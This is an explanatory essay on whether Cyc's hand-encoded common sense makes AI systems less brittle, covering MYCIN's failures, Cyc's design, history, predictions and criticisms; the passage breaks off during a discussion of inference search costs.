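# Does hand-encoded common sense make AI systems less brittle? The evidence from four decades of Cyc

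## Brittleness, common sense and the Cyc project

Cyc (pronounced "syke", from "encyclopedia") is an artificial intelligence project that began in Austin, Texas, in 1984 and continues today as a company, Cycorp. Its founder, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, set out to give a computer the everyday knowledge that nearly every adult has by having people write it down, statement by statement, in a formal language. He was responding to a weakness in the AI programs of the time, which did well on the problems their builders had in mind but badly, sometimes absurdly, on problems slightly different from those. Lenat hypothesized that the programs lacked common sense, and that a large enough store of it would prevent such failures. Four decades later, researchers still disagree about whether it does.

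### Brittleness

Expert systems apply hand-written rules to problems in one narrow field. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984) called them "brittle", meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers originally intended and usually don't recognise their own limitations. McCarthy had been arguing since 1958 that programs need common sense, and his complaint about brittleness became the starting point for Cyc. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the first full description of the project, quoted it near the beginning.

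McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about the patient, the symptoms and the laboratory results, then recommended a course of antibiotics. On the cases it was meant for, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But its rules dealt only with things like bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, and had no terms for doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

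In his section on *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), McCarthy wrote that if MYCIN is given a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, it will recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course was over, because cholera kills through fluid loss, which McCarthy noted continues while the antibiotic is working. MYCIN's rules led from findings to a treatment without predicting how the treatment would affect the patient, so the program could not detect that its advice was useless.

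Another gap in MYCIN was much less dangerous. Legionnaires' disease was not understood until after the program was finished, and a user who typed in an unfamiliar bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". Somebody would have to write new rules before MYCIN could help, but the doctor knew at once to look elsewhere. The cholera advice was worse because it looked just like MYCIN's good advice. McCarthy acknowledged that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, and that MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user supplied the common sense. The program never went into routine use, and the cholera case is hypothetical. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), Lenat loved to tell people about a more comic example, a program that had diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles.

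McCarthy's phrase "difficult to extend" covers both the work of maintaining a program and the program's behaviour in unusual cases. Lenat and colleagues separated the two. They used "brittleness" only for what happens when a program meets problems its builders did not foresee, and treated the work of adding knowledge as a separate bottleneck. Engineers who study accidents and resilience use the word in much the same way. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries. Brittleness therefore means failing badly just outside the conditions a system's builders planned for, usually with no sign that the system has passed a limit.

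### Graceful degradation

The usual name for the opposite is graceful degradation. A system that degrades gracefully, in the definition that Dix gives in *graceful degradation*, a textbook glossary entry, gets only slowly or marginally worse when things go wrong. *Brittle System Analysis* (1999) turns the contrast into a ratio borrowed from materials science. Let H, the "hardness", be the level of performance within the system's tolerance, and D, the "ductility", the level outside it. Then

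brittleness = H / D

A program that scores 90 on familiar cases and 30 on unfamiliar ones has a brittleness of 3. One that scores 40 and 30 has a brittleness of about 1.3, although it does no better on the unfamiliar cases and much worse on the familiar ones. A low ratio can therefore result from weak performance on familiar cases, so anyone comparing two systems needs to see D itself as well as the drop.

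A single score doesn't show what kind of errors a system makes. A system can degrade gracefully by making fewer errors in unfamiliar conditions, or by making safer ones. NIST, the US standards agency, includes both in robustness, saying that a system should maintain its performance across a variety of circumstances and, in unexpected settings, act in ways that minimise potential harm to people. For MYCIN, fewer errors would mean adding fluids to the cholera prescription. A safer error would be to reply that cholera is outside its field, perhaps with general advice to keep the patient alive and call a specialist. Declining to answer for this kind of reason is known as abstention. A test that counts only correct answers would mark the refusal and the fatal prescription as equally wrong.

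### Writing common sense down

Common-sense knowledge is what nearly every adult knows about everyday things, people and events, and so seldom writes down. Lenat and colleagues described it as what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, for instance that an object can't be in two places at once. One of the first articles they worked through was a short entry on coke, the fuel, which said that coke is what remains after heating bituminous coal without air, and that industry uses it to extract metals from ore. The entry left out that the metal must be worth much more than the ore and the coke, which readers infer without noticing. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives simpler examples. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat remarks that saying such things to another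 adult would probably confuse or insult them.

A program can't use these sentences as they stand. Somebody has to put them into a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and rules in a formal language that a program can reason with. Each fact or rule in it is an assertion. Take another of Lenat's examples:

*You have to be awake to eat.*

In simple logic this becomes

∀x ∀t ( Eats(x, t) → Awake(x, t) )

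or, read aloud, "for every x and every time t, if x eats at t, then x is awake at t". Suppose the knowledge base also contains the fact Eats(Maria, noon). The inference engine, which is the program that derives conclusions from a knowledge base, puts Maria in place of x and noon in place of t, and derives Awake(Maria, noon). If the knowledge base instead records that Maria was not awake at noon, the same rule yields the conclusion that she was not eating. Nobody had to write a second rule for that. McCarthy thought this kind of reuse essential. The fact that colliding objects often make a noise can help a robot to make a noise or avoid making one, and it can explain a noise or the lack of one, whereas an expert-system rule ties a fact to one particular procedure.

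Cyc's formal language, CycL, is a much extended version of this logic. It also limits what each term can apply to. The relation *biologicalMother*, for example, takes an animal and a female animal. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006) explain in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* that such constraints let the system reject the formal equivalent of "Julia gave birth to a prime number".

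Most everyday rules have exceptions, which plain logic handles awkwardly. Dogs have four legs, for example, but some dogs have three. Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are therefore true only by default, and more specific information can override them. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a technical overview for customers, describes how the system gathers and weighs the arguments for and against a conclusion. When there are strong arguments on both sides and no way to rank them, Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation. According to the overview, Cyc also has over 1,100 inference engines. Most handle one narrow kind of reasoning step, because a single general-purpose engine would be far too slow for a knowledge base of Cyc's size.

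Contradiction is the other difficulty. In classical logic a single contradiction lets a program derive anything, and no team of dozens could write millions of statements about the world without contradicting itself somewhere. "You can usually see people's noses" is true in a lit room and false in total darkness. At first Lenat's team stripped assertions of their context as far as possible and put them all into one pool. Later they divided the pool into microtheories, which are named sets of assertions that share assumptions and are consistent with one another, though not necessarily with the rest of the knowledge base. One microtheory about normal physical conditions assumes ordinary temperature and pressure throughout, so the assertion that fluorine is a gas doesn't have to repeat that assumption. Another might hold a young child's picture of the physical world, or a story with vampires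 in it. To carry an assertion from one microtheory to another, the system has to bring along any assumptions that the two don't share.

Microtheories matter for brittleness because Cyc uses them to record when a rule applies, but they can't guarantee that the system will pick the right microtheory. A conclusion that is sound under normal conditions will still be wrong if conditions stop being normal and the program has no information about the change.

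### Cyc from 1984 to the present

Lenat left Stanford in 1984 to lead AI research at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies that hoped to keep up with Japan's "fifth-generation" computing effort. The plan he and his colleagues published the next year had two phases. They would first encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, choosing articles as different from one another as possible and adding all the unstated knowledge a reader needs to understand them. They expected to encounter most of common sense in the process. Then, between 1988 and 1993, a staff of ten to fifty would add about 30,000 more articles, mainly by copying and editing the entries for similar ones. For example, they would adapt the entry for pewter to describe Britannia metal.

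Cycorp took over the project at the beginning of 1995 and later released two versions to outsiders. OpenCyc, which first appeared in 2002 and was free to anyone, consisted mostly of the classification of concepts and the definitions of terms. ResearchCyc, which came out in full in 2006 and was free for research, added much more of the detailed knowledge, along with a large lexicon and tools for handling English. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc around 2017, saying that people were mistaking it for the whole of Cyc. It was the only part most of them could inspect. An experiment with OpenCyc is therefore largely an experiment with Cyc's vocabulary, and a poor result provides little evidence about the full system.

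Lenat died on 31 August 2023, aged 72. Cycorp is still in Austin and now sells software mainly to hospitals. According to Cycorp's *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI*, more than 200 hospitals use the company's products for billing, disputes over denied claims, forecasting patients' care after discharge, and staffing. The company's own count of its customers doesn't show how the software behaves on cases its builders failed to foresee.

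The published sizes of Cyc are confusing, because they count different things.

| Year | Source | Vocabulary | Statements | What the statements are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Lenat | about 100,000 concepts | about 1 million | Axioms that people entered by hand; millions more that Cyc inferred and stored are left out |
| 2006 | Matuszek and colleagues | over 250,000 terms | over 2.2 million | All facts and rules in the full knowledge base |
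| 2006 | Matuszek and colleagues | 47,000 terms | 306,000 | OpenCyc only |
| 2021 | Cycorp | about 1.5 million concepts | over 25 million | General rules and assertions; specialist extensions are listed separately |

Cycorp's website also gives a figure of "trillions" for implicit axioms, which are statements that the inference engines could derive but no one has written. Yuxi Liu's long 2025 essay *Cyc*, which judges the project a failure, gives a total of about 30 million assertions in the passage that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*, but its abstract gives the figure as 30 million rules. The difference matters because an assertion can be a fact about one animal, such as "Fido is a dog", while a rule covers every case that fits it.

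Even a careful count of assertions is a poor measure of how much knowledge Cyc contains. Lenat called the exact number a red herring, with good reason. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995. One assertion that occupations are mostly separate, plus about a thousand exceptions such as "surgeons are doctors", replaced another million assertions such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A team that wanted an impressive total could have written out the million. The rise from 1 million statements to 25 million could therefore reflect a great increase in knowledge or a change in how people wrote it down.

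Lenat reported that Cyc had taken a "person-century" of work by 1995. Matuszek and colleagues put the total at about 900 person-years by 2006, and Cycorp put it at more than 2,000 by 2021, at an estimated cost of a quarter of a billion dollars. Lenat has since died, but *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) states that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose resource like the one Cyc aimed at in 1984 persists in the field. Michael Witbrock, who helped write the 2006 introduction to Cyc, is one of the paper's 32 authors.

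### The same charge against trained systems

Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, use "brittleness" to mean a failure to produce reasonable outcomes, or any outcome, on challenges just beyond the boundaries of a system's expertise. This definition does not require that people wrote the system's rules, and they argue that the old complaint about expert systems "applies equally well" to systems that learn from data, as most AI systems now do. They point to image classifiers that were accurate in general but misidentified an object in some shocking way, and to blunders by the GPT language models of the time. Their main example is driverless cars, which share the street with dogs, pedestrians and bad weather. When such a car meets a situation its training did not cover, they write, it has no common sense to fall back on.

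This was a call for a research programme, and its evidence is a collection of incidents reported by others. The incidents show that trained systems could fail in this way, but not how often they did or how they compared with hand-written systems. Far stronger models have long since replaced the ones involved.

Brachman and Levesque do not think Cyc had the remedy either. They distinguish common-sense knowledge from common sense, which is the ability to use that knowledge effectively to pursue ordinary practical goals. In their view, a system like Cyc is a kind of "fact calculator" for which a person supplies the question, decides what is relevant and presses the button. A system operating in the world would have to detect for itself that something unusual had happened, find the few facts that bear on it, and determine when to give up and try something else. On that view, a program could contain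 every fact about cholera and dehydration that MYCIN lacked and still prescribe two weeks of tetracycline if nothing prompted it to look them up.

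## The case for encoding common sense by hand

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues argued that when people's expertise runs out, they draw on increasingly general knowledge. They do so reluctantly, because general knowledge is less powerful than a specialist's rules, but it applies to far more situations. The expert systems of the day had no general knowledge to fall back on when their specialist rules failed, and Lenat and colleagues wanted Cyc to supply it.

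### Three kinds of general knowledge

In their account, general knowledge includes the facts in an encyclopedia and the common sense that its writers take for granted. People find and use both directly. Less obviously, general knowledge also includes everything a person knows about specific subjects, however far from the problem at hand. People apply that knowledge by analogy.

Their example is a doctor who has run out of ideas and begins to think of treatment as a war against the disease. Military advice about containing an enemy suggests containing the infection. A commander might also take a small risk to learn how the enemy behaves, and the doctor might give the infection some minor chances for the same reason.

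Cyc's early format for storing knowledge gave the team a way to program analogy. Each concept had a frame, a record with named slots for its properties, and finding an analogy meant matching the slots of two frames. The frame for irrigating listed plants as the recipients and growing as what it helps them do. The frame for teaching had students and learning in the same slots. "Medicine as warfare" would match dozens of frames at once, pairing bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons. If the knowledge base had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, Cyc would suggest creating one and make most of the substitutions itself.

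Slot matching also turns up useless analogies. Lenat and colleagues gave the example of juries, which have twelve members, and doughnuts, which come in twelves. They saw a more serious danger in analogies that work well in one situation but are a "fatal trap" in a nearly identical one, such as the idea that nuclear weapons are like conventional weapons. A program that relied on such an analogy would have the brittleness they wanted to avoid, and they hoped to write rules for recognising these cases. They admitted it was difficult to give an example of far-flung analogy that didn't look contrived, and wrote that the test would be Cyc's performance once it contained enough specific knowledge.

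### The doctor's interview

Their most complete example needs only common sense. It begins with a rule that a medical expert might type into an ordinary expert system:

IF AskedInInterview(doctor, patient, "Do you have x?") = Yes, THEN Has(patient, x)

The rule works for many patients, but the system makes a wrong diagnosis when someone lies about, say, a family history of insanity. The builders can add an exception, "unless the patient might lie about x", but they then have to list the things people lie about. They may well overlook some, and will have to update the list as new diseases appear and attitudes change.

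Lenat and colleagues blamed a "knowledge illusion". People find the rule sensible because they already know about doctors, patients and interviews. The program treats AskedInInterview only as a function that returns yes, no or unknown, much like a laboratory test. The rule would work the same if the expert had typed "If the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C)".

With Cyc, the expert has to connect each new term to something already in the knowledge base. For AskedInInterview, the expert browses down from the most general concepts through mental processes and communication, and marks the interview question as a kind of Querying. The expert also specifies that the variable "patient" ranges over Patients and "x" over Symptoms. If there is no frame for Patients yet, the expert can copy the one for Students, which records that students are people who receive a service, and change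 the service to medical care.

The expert contributes only one fact about interviews, their link to Querying. The knowledge base already describes querying as a form of two-way communication. It also holds two constraints on Communicating, that the recipient can understand the message and that the communicator wants to convey it. Remembering has one constraint, that the memory is accurate. Cyc then works out the exceptions as follows.

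1. A user or another program requests all the ways an interview question can fail. Cyc finds no such list under AskedInInterview. Its standing procedure is to look up how to calculate a missing value before giving up.
2. The definition calls for the failures of every smaller action that makes up the interview. Cyc assembles those actions by climbing from AskedInInterview through Querying to Communicating, Remembering and still more general concepts, and puts the doctor and the patient in the right roles along the way.
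3. None of these actions has a list of failures either, so Cyc looks up the definition of a failure. An action fails when one of its constraints doesn't hold.
4. Cyc collects the constraints and negates each one. CanUnderstand(patient, doctor, question), for example, becomes ¬CanUnderstand(patient, doctor, question).

An interview has a question and an answer, each with two constraints, and two acts of remembering with one constraint each. That makes 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6 exceptions.

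| Constraint | Exception concerning the patient | Exception concerning the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient can understand the message | The patient didn't understand the question | The doctor misunderstood the reply |
| The communicator wants to convey it | The patient didn't want to give the true answer | The doctor didn't really want to ask the true question |
| The memory is accurate | The patient misremembered the answer | The doctor misremembered the significance of the answer |

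Nobody had to write a rule about lying to doctors, and the same three constraints would produce matching exceptions for a detective questioning a witness. General knowledge can also rule out exceptions. For example, because patients receive a service from doctors, Cyc could infer that a doctor is unlikely to mislead a patient on purpose.

This works only if the constraints are already in Cyc. Without the one on Remembering, two of the six exceptions would disappear, and nothing in the output would show that they were missing. The exceptions are also very general. "The patient didn't want to give the true answer" applies equally to questions about a sore throat and about illegal drugs. To tell the two apart, Cyc would need knowledge about what embarrasses people, which the builders of the original system had trouble listing. Lenat and colleagues could reply that Cyc would derive this from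 more general knowledge about human motives, but the example doesn't include that step.

They also thought no script for a complicated real-world action could ever be complete, because one can always break the action into smaller steps and find further ways for it to fail. The patient might be deaf, the doctor might take silence for "I don't know", or background noise might drown out a word. But they argued that further exceptions become less and less likely, so Cyc would return an early answer, continue searching in the background, and revise its conclusions if it found an exception that applied. This makes sense when unlikely exceptions are also unimportant. If one of them is fatal, as cholera was in McCarthy's example, the search may reach it too late.

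Cyc could generate the exceptions when the expert enters the rule, or wait until the expert system gets stuck. Waiting saves work, but the program has to detect that it is stuck, which MYCIN would not have done with the cholera patient. Lenat and colleagues reported no trial of the method on actual diagnoses, so the example shows how common sense could supply exceptions but not how many mistakes they would prevent.

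### Catching impossible data

Common sense might also help a program detect that something is wrong, even when it has no better answer to offer. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), in which Cycorp's staff restate the case for hand-encoding, describes an expert system that approves a car loan because the applicant, who is eighteen, is listed as having held the same job for twenty years. The job would have had to start two years before the applicant was born, but the system has no rule that connects age to employment. The applicant probably meant two years, or twenty months. Panton and colleagues point out that a similar slip could be much more dangerous in medicine, where swapping a patient's age and weight could cause a badly wrong dose.

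A working prototype for this kind of check existed by 1995. Lenat described using Cyc to search company records for employees who were listed as starting work before they were born or as being their own emergency contacts. Comparing several tables could also reveal people who seemed to have charged dinner in different cities on the same night. A system that stops at such a record fails more safely than one that carries on, even if it can't work out the right value. It will still miss a wrong number that is possible, such as an age of 38 instead of 83.

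### The breadth hypothesis

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) turned the fallback argument into a hypothesis about intelligence in general. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped build Dendral, an early expert system that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut this to 14,715,814, and two further sources of chemical knowledge reduced it to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements then left one. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program's competence comes mainly from specific knowledge of its subject, and called this the Knowledge Principle.

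The Breadth Hypothesis holds that when specific knowledge runs out, intelligent performance often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge, drawing analogies with distant fields, or both. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a sheer drop at the edge. People have a much broader plateau, and "their fall is more graceful", partly because layers of weaker, more general knowledge cushion it.

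They describe an engineer with a faulty circuit of an unfamiliar design. The engineer can still use general electronics, the handbook data for each component, and experience with the same manufacturer's other products. After that, the engineer can try rougher ideas, such as thinking of the current as water and looking for leaks, switching the device off and on, or hitting it. Each of these is less likely to work than proper expertise but better than nothing.

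Another of their examples involves a factory scheduling system and a milling machine. Someone accidentally drills a hole through the machine's base plate. Most people would realise that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through the hole. The scheduling system can't infer this because it represents the machine at one fixed level of detail, which doesn't include the base plate. More scheduling rules of the same kind wouldn't help. The system would need to represent the machine as a solid object with parts, and to include the fact that things fall through holes.

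Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that they had less evidence for the hypothesis than for the Knowledge Principle, and wrote that they would otherwise have called it the Breadth Principle. They relied mainly on the limits of existing programs. A program that reads "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" can't tell from the grammar who was flying. Lenat's discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, had also stalled. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and surprised him hundreds of times before stalling. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed its small stock of initial knowledge, which they compared to a campfire too far from the trees to set them alight.

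These cases show that programs with little general knowledge get stuck. Nobody had yet built a program with much more of it, so whether one would keep going was untested. Lenat and Feigenbaum said the evidence would take several years to arrive, because the first serious attempts, Cyc and a Japanese dictionary project, had just begun.

They also named tasks for which the hypothesis might be inapplicable or even harmful, including perception, movement, and some tasks that a system has to perform in small fractions of a second. They planned to describe human perception and movement in Cyc well enough for the program to understand people doing such things and to reason simply about them, which is a more modest aim than having Cyc see or move.

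Lenat was still making this argument in 2017, after the programs that inspired it had fallen out of use. In *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence Is Not Enough*, he complained that Siri, Alexa and Google were brittle too. He had asked Google how tall the US president was when Donald Trump was born, and got an answer only after asking separately for Trump's birth date, the president on that date and that president's height. The facts were all online, but the search engine didn't put them together. Language models can now answer questions of this kind, so the example gives the argument much less support than it did.

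In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that fixing one such failure will inevitably leave others like it, and describes Cyc as an attempt at a deeper and more robust answer. He quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, whose group has used Cyc's representations for decades. Forbus credits the project with the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can scale to significant portions of common sense, and considers Cyc's knowledge base the most expressive in existence. The fallback argument depends on how much Cyc can represent, but Forbus's claims don't establish that Cyc finds the right knowledge when a program needs it.

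### From hand-coding to reading

Lenat did not want people to go on writing assertions forever. He wanted them to write enough for Cyc to learn the rest by reading, and he thought that reading could not come first. In his 1995 article he compared two sentences:

*The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence.*

*The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence.*

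The two sentences have the same grammar, but "they" means the police in one and the demonstrators in the other. A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrations to see this. Panton and colleagues add that even a program with perfect grammar would not find the most basic knowledge in books, because hardly anyone writes down that people who die stay dead. A program therefore needs some common sense before it can read, so it can't get that initial common sense by reading.

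Lenat and Feigenbaum expected hand-coding to proceed at a fairly steady rate, while learning from language would speed up as the knowledge base grew and eventually become faster than hand-coding. Later, the system would reach the limits of what people know and have to learn by doing its own research.

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that full breadth would take about a million frames, and supported the figure with three rough calculations. Cyc's plan called for 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each, or 900,000. The Japanese project expected 200,000 words, with a frame for each word in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that people add four items an hour to their long-term memory, or 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours between birth and age 21. The agreement between these calculations gives the estimate less support than it seems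 to, because each depends on a guessed rate or ratio. Estimates based on the number of connections in the brain were far higher, but Lenat and Feigenbaum set them aside because nobody knew how those connections store memories.

They thought a system might need only 20 to 50 per cent of the million to communicate and draw analogies successfully. They estimated that building a useful knowledge base would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade.

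### Predictions and their dates

Lenat attached a date to the moment when automatic learning would overtake hand-coding. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, an editorial he wrote during Cyc's first decade, he noted that the project had begun in September 1984 and that the crossover was still due ten years later. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the title was "September 1, 1994". The predictions that outsiders could in principle check are these:

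| Made in | Prediction | Due | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Each new encyclopedia article will need about 0.1 new common-sense entries, down from dozens of frames | After the first few thousand articles | Count the new entries per article |
| 1985 | Programs connected to Cyc will perform better, and analogy will sometimes rescue them | Trials between 1988 and 1993 | Run the same programs with and without Cyc, and record what rescued them |
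| 1987 | Under a million frames will bring a significant gain in performance | About a decade of work | Measure performance as the knowledge base grows |
| 1987 | A decade of hand-coding and a decade of reading will give human-level breadth and depth of knowledge | About two decades of work | Compare Cyc with people on questions its builders haven't seen |
| First decade of Cyc | Automatic learning will overtake hand-coding | September 1994 | Compare how much knowledge arrives by each route |
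| 1995 | Cyc could help word processors to check content, for instance by flagging a promised topic that the author never discusses | About 2005 | Try it on documents with known faults |

Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis strong, the basis for their staged programme moderate, and the evidence that anyone could complete it before 2000 only suggestive. Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd had started Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success".

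The crossover did not happen on time. Lenat's 1995 article still described the project as moving towards it. In 2006 Panton and colleagues wrote that people had to craft Cyc's general knowledge by hand, which they called tedious. They also wrote that Cyc's language abilities would let it "start down the road" towards reading. The publication list on Cycorp's website shows that its staff were still working on reading as a research problem in 2015.

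The project also took more labour and money than planned. Cycorp's own count of person-years is at least ten times the 1987 estimate, and Liu's total of $200 million is four times the estimated cost, without adjusting for inflation. Panton and colleagues recalled that the original plan allowed more labour, with two to ten person-centuries for each ten-year stage. Even by that plan, the project had used enough labour for at least two full stages without completing the second.

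Late delivery and high costs show that the builders misjudged the work, but not whether the knowledge makes programs less brittle. A knowledge base that took twice as long to write could still do what its builders hoped. The 1985 prediction about new entries per article is more relevant to that question. If the number never fell, common sense would have no natural limit, and Lenat and colleagues thought they might then have to connect Cyc to simulations of the world to keep it from exploding in size. The published totals can't show whether the number fell, because they don't record how many new entries each article required.

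The prediction about connected programs bears most directly on brittleness, but it came with the qualification that if Cyc failed to improve the programs, it might not yet be big enough to have passed the "knee of the curve". Without a figure for the knee, any failure could count as a reason to continue. Two later statements make the claim easier to test. Lenat and Feigenbaum promised a significant gain from under a million frames, and Lenat wrote in 1995 that a million hand-written axioms were meant to serve as a "critical mass" for further learning. Frames and axioms are different units, but Cyc had about a million axioms by then, so it was fair to start looking for the gain.

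Lenat himself asked at the end of the 1995 article how far a user would get with something simpler that lacked common sense. "Nobody knows," he wrote; "the question will be settled empirically." He had described a suitable experiment ten years earlier, which was to connect Cyc to other programs and measure how much better they performed. To test brittleness, the experiment would have to use problems that neither Cyc's builders nor the programs' builders had foreseen.

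## The case that hand-written knowledge is itself brittle

A program connected to Cyc could still fail on a problem that nobody foresaw. The fact it needs might be missing, or the program might be unable to match the fact to the situation or find it among millions of others in time. Some philosophers also doubt that common sense consists of facts at all, in which case writing down more of them would be of limited use. Most of these objections come from outsiders, but the best evidence on slow search comes from Cycorp's own engineers.

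### Missing facts and endless exceptions

MYCIN once suggested prior amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy, as a diagnosis for a man. The program had no fact from which to conclude that he could not have had the test. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied AI researchers at work in the 1980s and 1990s, used this example, and *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) repeats it in a survey of the criticism of Cyc. Anyone can add the missing fact about pregnancy, and Cyc's builders would say their project exists to add such facts. But somebody has to think of each fact first, and the people who write knowledge bases can overlook the obvious as easily as anyone else.

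The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whom Provo quotes, treats this as part of the frame problem, the old AI puzzle of how a program can work out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. If you carry a table into the next room, the lamp standing on it moves too, and the table stays the same colour. If the lamp's cord is too short, it pulls out of the wall and the lamp goes out. A person sees all this without effort, but a program needs either a rule for each effect or a general rule from which the effects follow, and the general rule will have exceptions.

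One of the Cyc team's own examples shows how exceptions accumulate. The rule is that you are unlikely to get a speeding ticket if you drive less than five miles an hour over the limit. The team had already restricted it to America in the middle or late twentieth century. Alison Adam, who examined Cyc from the standpoint of feminist philosophy, objected that the rule still leaves out the driver's race, gender and age, which may affect who gets a ticket. School zones and towns that depend on income from fines could require further exceptions.

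Cyc's builders had an answer to much of this criticism. Nobody has to write every fact, because many follow from general knowledge, as six exceptions followed from three constraints in the doctor's interview. Default rules also remain useful when they have exceptions. In 1995 Lenat described the aim as representing the common cases and reasoning about them efficiently, which is a sensible engineering goal, although brittleness concerns the uncommon cases.

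The damage depends on what is missing. If Cyc lacks a rule, it will often find no proof and give no answer, and the user knows to look elsewhere, as with MYCIN and Legionnaires' disease. A missing exception is worse, because the broad default rules that let Cyc deal with unforeseen cases can then produce a wrong answer with no sign that anything is missing. If nobody had entered the exception "surgeons are doctors", for example, Cyc would have concluded from its general assertion about occupations that a surgeon is not a doctor.

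### Symbols that don't fit the situation

Even a complete set of facts would be useless to a program that couldn't tell which of them applied. Gunning (2018) made this his main criticism of Cyc in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written for DARPA, the US military's research agency. He called Cyc impressive, but wrote that it had not become a generally useful common-sense service, primarily because it "suffers from the brittleness of symbolic logic".

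He argues that a formal symbol either applies to a thing or doesn't, while human concepts have vague boundaries. The symbols therefore never quite match the concepts they stand for or the questions people ask in ordinary English. Developers have to adjust Cyc's general vocabulary for each application, and the system becomes so complex that they find it hard to understand and use.

Provo gives an example from Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers edit. The entry labeled "ice cream" in English is labeled "gelato" in Italian. A separate entry is labeled "gelato" in English and "gelato italiano" in Italian, and its description specifies the percentages of milk fat and air. A program that looks up the Italian word "gelato" could land on either entry. If it picks the wrong one, it may reason correctly and still answer a different question, whereas a word with no match would at least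 produce no answer.

The same difficulty arises with things a program has to see. Gunning asked whether an elephant can fit through a doorway. He suggested that people answer by quickly simulating it in their heads, using memories of how things look and how it feels to move among them. A program that works from statements would need the width of an elephant, the width of the doorway and a rule for comparing them. For a particular elephant and doorway, it would need another system to supply the measurements, and its answer would be only as good as those measurements. Gunning thought the lack of concepts tied to perception and movement was perhaps the most critical limitation of all the existing approaches, including those that learned from text.

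Cyc's builders never claimed to have solved perception, and Lenat and Feigenbaum had doubted that their hypothesis covered it. Cyc's lexicon connects English words to its symbols, and the builders can split a concept when one symbol proves too coarse. Splitting makes the vocabulary more exact but gives a program more near matches to choose between.

Sharp symbols also have an advantage, because Cyc can link many statements into one argument when each symbol keeps the same meaning throughout, though somebody has to get that meaning right at the start. A rival system, NELL, had been reading the web continuously since 2010 and had collected 120 million statements, each with a level of confidence. Gunning found this approach much easier to scale up than hand-coding, but judged that ambiguity and inconsistency mostly prevented such systems from reasoning beyond simple look-up.

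Gunning gave no measurements of how often Cyc misread a question, and he was arguing for new research. He also wrote in 2018, before language models became good at translating ordinary English into formal notation. That progress may have made the mismatch of words less serious, but it doesn't settle whether the formal concepts have useful boundaries.

### Facts that the program can't find in time

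Cyc usually answers a question by working backwards. To prove that Maria is awake, the inference engine looks for rules that conclude that someone is awake, such as "if x eats, then x is awake", and then tries to prove the condition, that Maria is eating. If that isn't a stored fact, it looks for rules that conclude that someone is eating, and so on. Other rules might conclude that Maria is awake because she is driving or giving a lecture, and trying each one starts another search.

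If b rules apply at every step and the proof is n steps deep, the number of paths is

b × b × ... × b = bⁿ

Ten rules and two steps give 100 paths. *Identifying Useful Inference Paths in Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases by Retrograde Analysis* (Sharma and Goolsbey, 2017) reports that over 2,000 of Cyc's rules bear on questions about what kind of thing something is. A proof that uses such rules twice could therefore require the engine to examine 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million, paths. The table continues the calculation, assuming a computer checks a million paths a second.

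| Steps (n) | Paths if b = 10 | Paths if b = 2,000 | Time to check them all if b = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.002 seconds |
| 2 | 100 | 4 million | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 billion | 2.2 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 trillion | 185 days |

This is a worst case, since few questions have 2,000 applicable rules at every step and the engine can stop at the first proof. But the formula counts only one condition per rule, while Cyc's rules have an average of 2.55 conditions, each of which the engine may have to prove separately.

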